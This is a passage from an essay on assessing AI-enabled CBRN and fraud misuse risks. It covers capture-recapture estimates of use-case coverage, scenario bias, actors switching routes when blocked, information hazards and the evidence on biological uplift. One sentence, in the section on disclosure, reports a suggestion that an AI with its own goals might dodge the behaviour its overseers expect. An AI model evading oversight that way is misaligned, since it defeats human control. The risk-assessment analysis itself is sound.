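Together, the teams have found 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 different cases, which gives an estimated coverage of 70%. With such small numbers, the estimate is rough even under ideal conditions, and the real total could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to the low sixties.

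The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every case is equally easy to find. Real teams read the same papers and remember the same attacks, so they tend to find and miss the same cases. If there were another 50 use-cases that neither team would ever think of, the lists would look the same and the formula would still give 50, but the true total would be 100 and the coverage only 35%. If both teams left out radiological weapons, the overlap between their lists would not reveal it. The estimate is therefore usually too low and is safer to treat as a minimum.

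Shared assumptions are a realistic worry in this field. Peppin and colleagues examined four early studies of chatbots and biological attacks, and one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of them. It would help to choose teams with different starting points. One could begin with attackers and their goals, and the other with a survey of AI tools. But if the teams' specialities hardly overlap, the estimate may be too high. With only five cases in common, it doubles to 100, although the teams may just have searched different parts of the domain.

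The teams also have to agree on when two entries are the same case. "Help with printing" and "advice on a faulty print" could count as one match or none, and a few such decisions would change the result considerably. Someone outside both teams should make these decisions, using a rule fixed in advance.

Ackerman and colleagues may already have the data to try this method. Several people wrote questions for each task, and the team merged the duplicates. If the team recorded who wrote each question, it could estimate how many questions each task still lacks. That would be a useful check on the benchmark, although it could not reveal a missing task.

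### Known history and persuasive detail

Experts tend to imagine attacks that resemble past ones. Righetti compared the attackers he imagined with assassins and burglars, and Gupta and colleagues based their attacker profiles on real types of offender. Carpenter and colleagues call the danger in this the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the tendency to believe that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened.

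Past attacks are still worth considering, because Bajema and Zarka's interviewees thought that attackers mostly keep to methods they know. If so, a list built from past attacks would include many of the most likely future ones. It would be weakest where AI makes it practical to use a method that earlier attackers could not. Non-experts, who wrote some of Ackerman and colleagues' questions, may be less attached to precedent, and a survey of tools can reveal possibilities that have no precedent.

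Writing imaginative scenarios creates a different problem, because details make a story more convincing and less likely at the same time. To illustrate this, suppose a scenario says that a banknote forger works alone, is under 30, lives in a city, uses a free chatbot and spends the notes at weekends. If each detail has a 50% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

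0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

Many readers would find this forger easier to believe in than "someone who forges banknotes", even though the shorter description covers every such forger. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. In one of their experiments in 1982, one group of professional forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations as more likely than another group rated a break for any reason.

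The low figure does not show that forgery in general is unlikely. Five details that can each be true or false produce 32 versions of the forger. Each version has a 3% chance, but together they cover every forger. An analyst should use a detailed scenario as an example of a class and estimate the probability of the class separately.

For this reason, the narrow scenarios in the 2026 trial do not invalidate its comparisons. The trial measured how much a model helps someone who is already in the scenario, and that help does not depend on how common such people are. It would be a mistake to quote the graders' estimates of success as the chance that an attack will happen.

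### Separating the storytellers from the estimators

Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure that keeps the detail but limits its influence. One group writes a scenario, with its actors, events and turning points. A separate group of underwriters, people who price risks for insurers, then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisation in charge combines these figures with estimates for events that have happened, publishes the scenario and the new total, and commissions the next scenario.

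Separating the people who write a scenario from those who judge it matters because people who have spent weeks on a scenario may come to believe in it. An underwriter who had no part in writing it can decide that it is vivid but almost impossible. Some of the six assessments separate these roles more than others. In the 2026 trial, one group wrote the plans and another graded them. Righetti devised his scenario and estimated its probability himself. His reviewers would have been more independent if he had sent them the scenario without his figures.

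The mathematics divides events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has imagined. For an imagined event, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ, where λ is the number of times a year it should occur and ξ is the average loss. An analyst who relies on experience notices such events only with probability π, and so misjudges the yearly loss on average by

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

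Suppose the underwriters expect a new kind of banknote fraud once every 50 years, with a loss of €5 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × €5 million = €100,000 a year. If analysts who rely on history have a 30% chance of considering this fraud, they will underestimate the yearly loss by 0.7 × €100,000 = €70,000 on average.

This shows the error that comes from leaving out imagined events, but it does not prove that the procedure makes estimates more accurate. The formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, and the model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. Forecasters predicted about five times as many successes among novices with AI as Hong and colleagues observed, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. If underwriters exaggerate to a similar extent, adding more scenarios would make the total less accurate.

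Carpenter and colleagues consider part of this problem. If the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, one inflated estimate could lead a regulator to delay or ban a technology without good reason, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it. Their procedure corrects the exaggeration only if underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. They assume this in part of their analysis but have no data on it.

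They have not tried the procedure on AI risks either, and say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. Cyberattacks would be a sensible place to start, because enough incidents happen each year to compare the underwriters' estimates with events. The same comparison would take far too long for CBRN attacks.

### When a blocked actor takes another route

A safeguard that blocks one use-case may lead an actor to switch to another. For example, a 1993 study of terrorism by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. An analyst who had listed only hijackings would have overestimated the detectors' benefit.

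In an invented example, a thousand amateurs use a design program to forge banknotes, and 2% of them, or 20, succeed. The program's developer then blocks all thousand. Four hundred give up, and the other 600 buy forged notes from a criminal ring instead. If 1.5% of those buyers, or nine, spend the notes undetected, the block has prevented 11 successes, not 20.

If shops instead trained their cashiers and halved the chance of passing a forged note by either route, ten of the original 20 would fail. This would prevent almost as many successes as blocking the program completely, and the forgers would gain nothing by switching routes. With both measures, between four and five would succeed.

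To compare safeguards this way, an analyst has to see how the routes are connected. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws each risk as a flowchart from hazard to event to consequence. The hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a capable AI system; the event is what happens when someone misuses it; and the consequence is the damage. Safeguards can act upstream, for example by limiting what a biological design tool can do, or downstream, by making a pandemic less likely or less severe. Some downstream measures work whichever tool the attacker used.

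Chin's flowcharts are only a starting point. They cover one scenario per risk, and the only CBRN example is biological. They include no probabilities, and Chin acknowledges that there may be other plausible routes. A chart with a single attacker and a single tool cannot show whether blocked actors would switch to another route. To show this, an analyst would need to draw at least two routes, mark the stages they share and estimate how many blocked actors would move from one to the other.

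The paper also classifies each risk along seven dimensions and suggests safeguards for each class. It labels the "reach" of CBRN risk as internalised, which it defines as harm that falls mainly on people directly involved in the activity. This label is questionable because most victims of a mass attack would have had no part in the activity that led to it. The paper recommends assessing a system's effects on outsiders only for risks with an external reach, so someone who followed the classification could skip that step.

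A simpler improvement is to add an eighth entry to each use-case for what the actor would probably do if that route were closed. Like the baseline, it would describe the actor's alternatives, and analysts could use it to identify which cases to assess together.

### What a detailed list could give away

A good list of use-cases could help an attacker as well as a defender. The assessment attached to each case may be the most sensitive part, since a ranking of the hardest steps and the AI systems that help with them would save an attacker a lot of searching. Ackerman and colleagues restrict access to their task list for this reason, and the Global Risk Index does not name the tools it rated.

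According to Bengio and colleagues, studying how AI helps with weapons development, or publishing the results, could also inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often test people on harmless tasks that require similar skills. Some withhold their results altogether, which makes it harder to compare studies.

Carpenter and colleagues have not fully resolved this conflict. Their procedure involves publishing every scenario so that governments, insurers and companies can learn from it, but they accept that malicious actors might learn from it too. They also suggest keeping some scenarios from AI systems, because a system with goals of its own might avoid the behaviour its overseers expect and do something they have not imagined. Such secrecy would slow the exchange of ideas between scenario writers.

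Secrecy also makes gaps in a list harder to find. A reasonable compromise is to publish the list's dimensions, the rule for building it, the number of cases and the reasons for leaving out whole categories, but show the cases themselves only to vetted people. Readers could have spotted the missing radiological category from this information alone.

Capture-recapture fits this arrangement well because it needs only the length of each team's list and the number of use-cases that appear on both. Two vetted teams could give their lists to a trusted third party, who would count the matches and publish only the three numbers, such as 20, 25 and 10, without revealing any use-cases. For the estimate to be useful, the people who vet the teams would need to admit some members with unusual backgrounds, not only specialists who already know each other's work.

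### How speculative are the threats?

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues questioned whether the evidence justified so much attention to AI and biological risk. They examined the claims that chatbots help people find information and plan an attack, and that biological tools help them create something harmful. They described the studies as "nascent" and "often speculative in nature", and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They asked researchers to analyse the whole chain from intention to harm, focus on models built for biology, and develop more precise threat models and better-controlled tests.

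Their evidence supported their criticism of the studies better than their reassurance about the models. They stated that every study with an internet baseline found a non-significant increase in risk, but they also listed a test by Anthropic that reported "minor uplift", with no clear information about its statistical significance. RAND's trial was too small to rule out a meaningful gain. The evidence justified saying that nobody had demonstrated a large effect, but not that the effect was small.

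By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had more evidence. One model had outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In one trial, apparently Anthropic's from 2025, models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet did on tasks standing in for parts of a weapons project. A biological model had designed a heavily modified virus, though one that infects only bacteria. Bengio and colleagues still call the evidence of real-world uplift mixed and want larger studies. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, published the same month, was larger but did not settle whether models provide such uplift.

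The later evidence makes the 2024 verdict on the models out of date, but much of the criticism of the research still applies. Bengio and colleagues report that studies of how AI affects real weapons development remain rare, and that evaluations usually examine one AI system at a time, although a real project might use several. They cannot tell whether this makes the results too high or too low. Peppin and colleagues had asked for analysis of the whole chain to address the same weakness. Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor contributed to both publications, so the two do not come from opposing camps.

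The advice to concentrate on models built for biology has aged less well, because general models can now operate the specialised ones.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues quote the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden on those who warn of a danger. Developers who add safeguards because they cannot rule out that their models could help novices put the burden on those who would declare a model safe. Bengio and colleagues call the choice an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

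The evidence needed to justify a measure can reasonably vary with the measure. An untested but plausible use-case is a good enough reason to run a trial, or to add a filter that the developer can remove if the trial finds nothing. Closing a biological tool to legitimate researchers is much more disruptive, and the case for it should include a baseline, evidence about the later stages of the pathway and an estimate of how many attackers would use something else instead.
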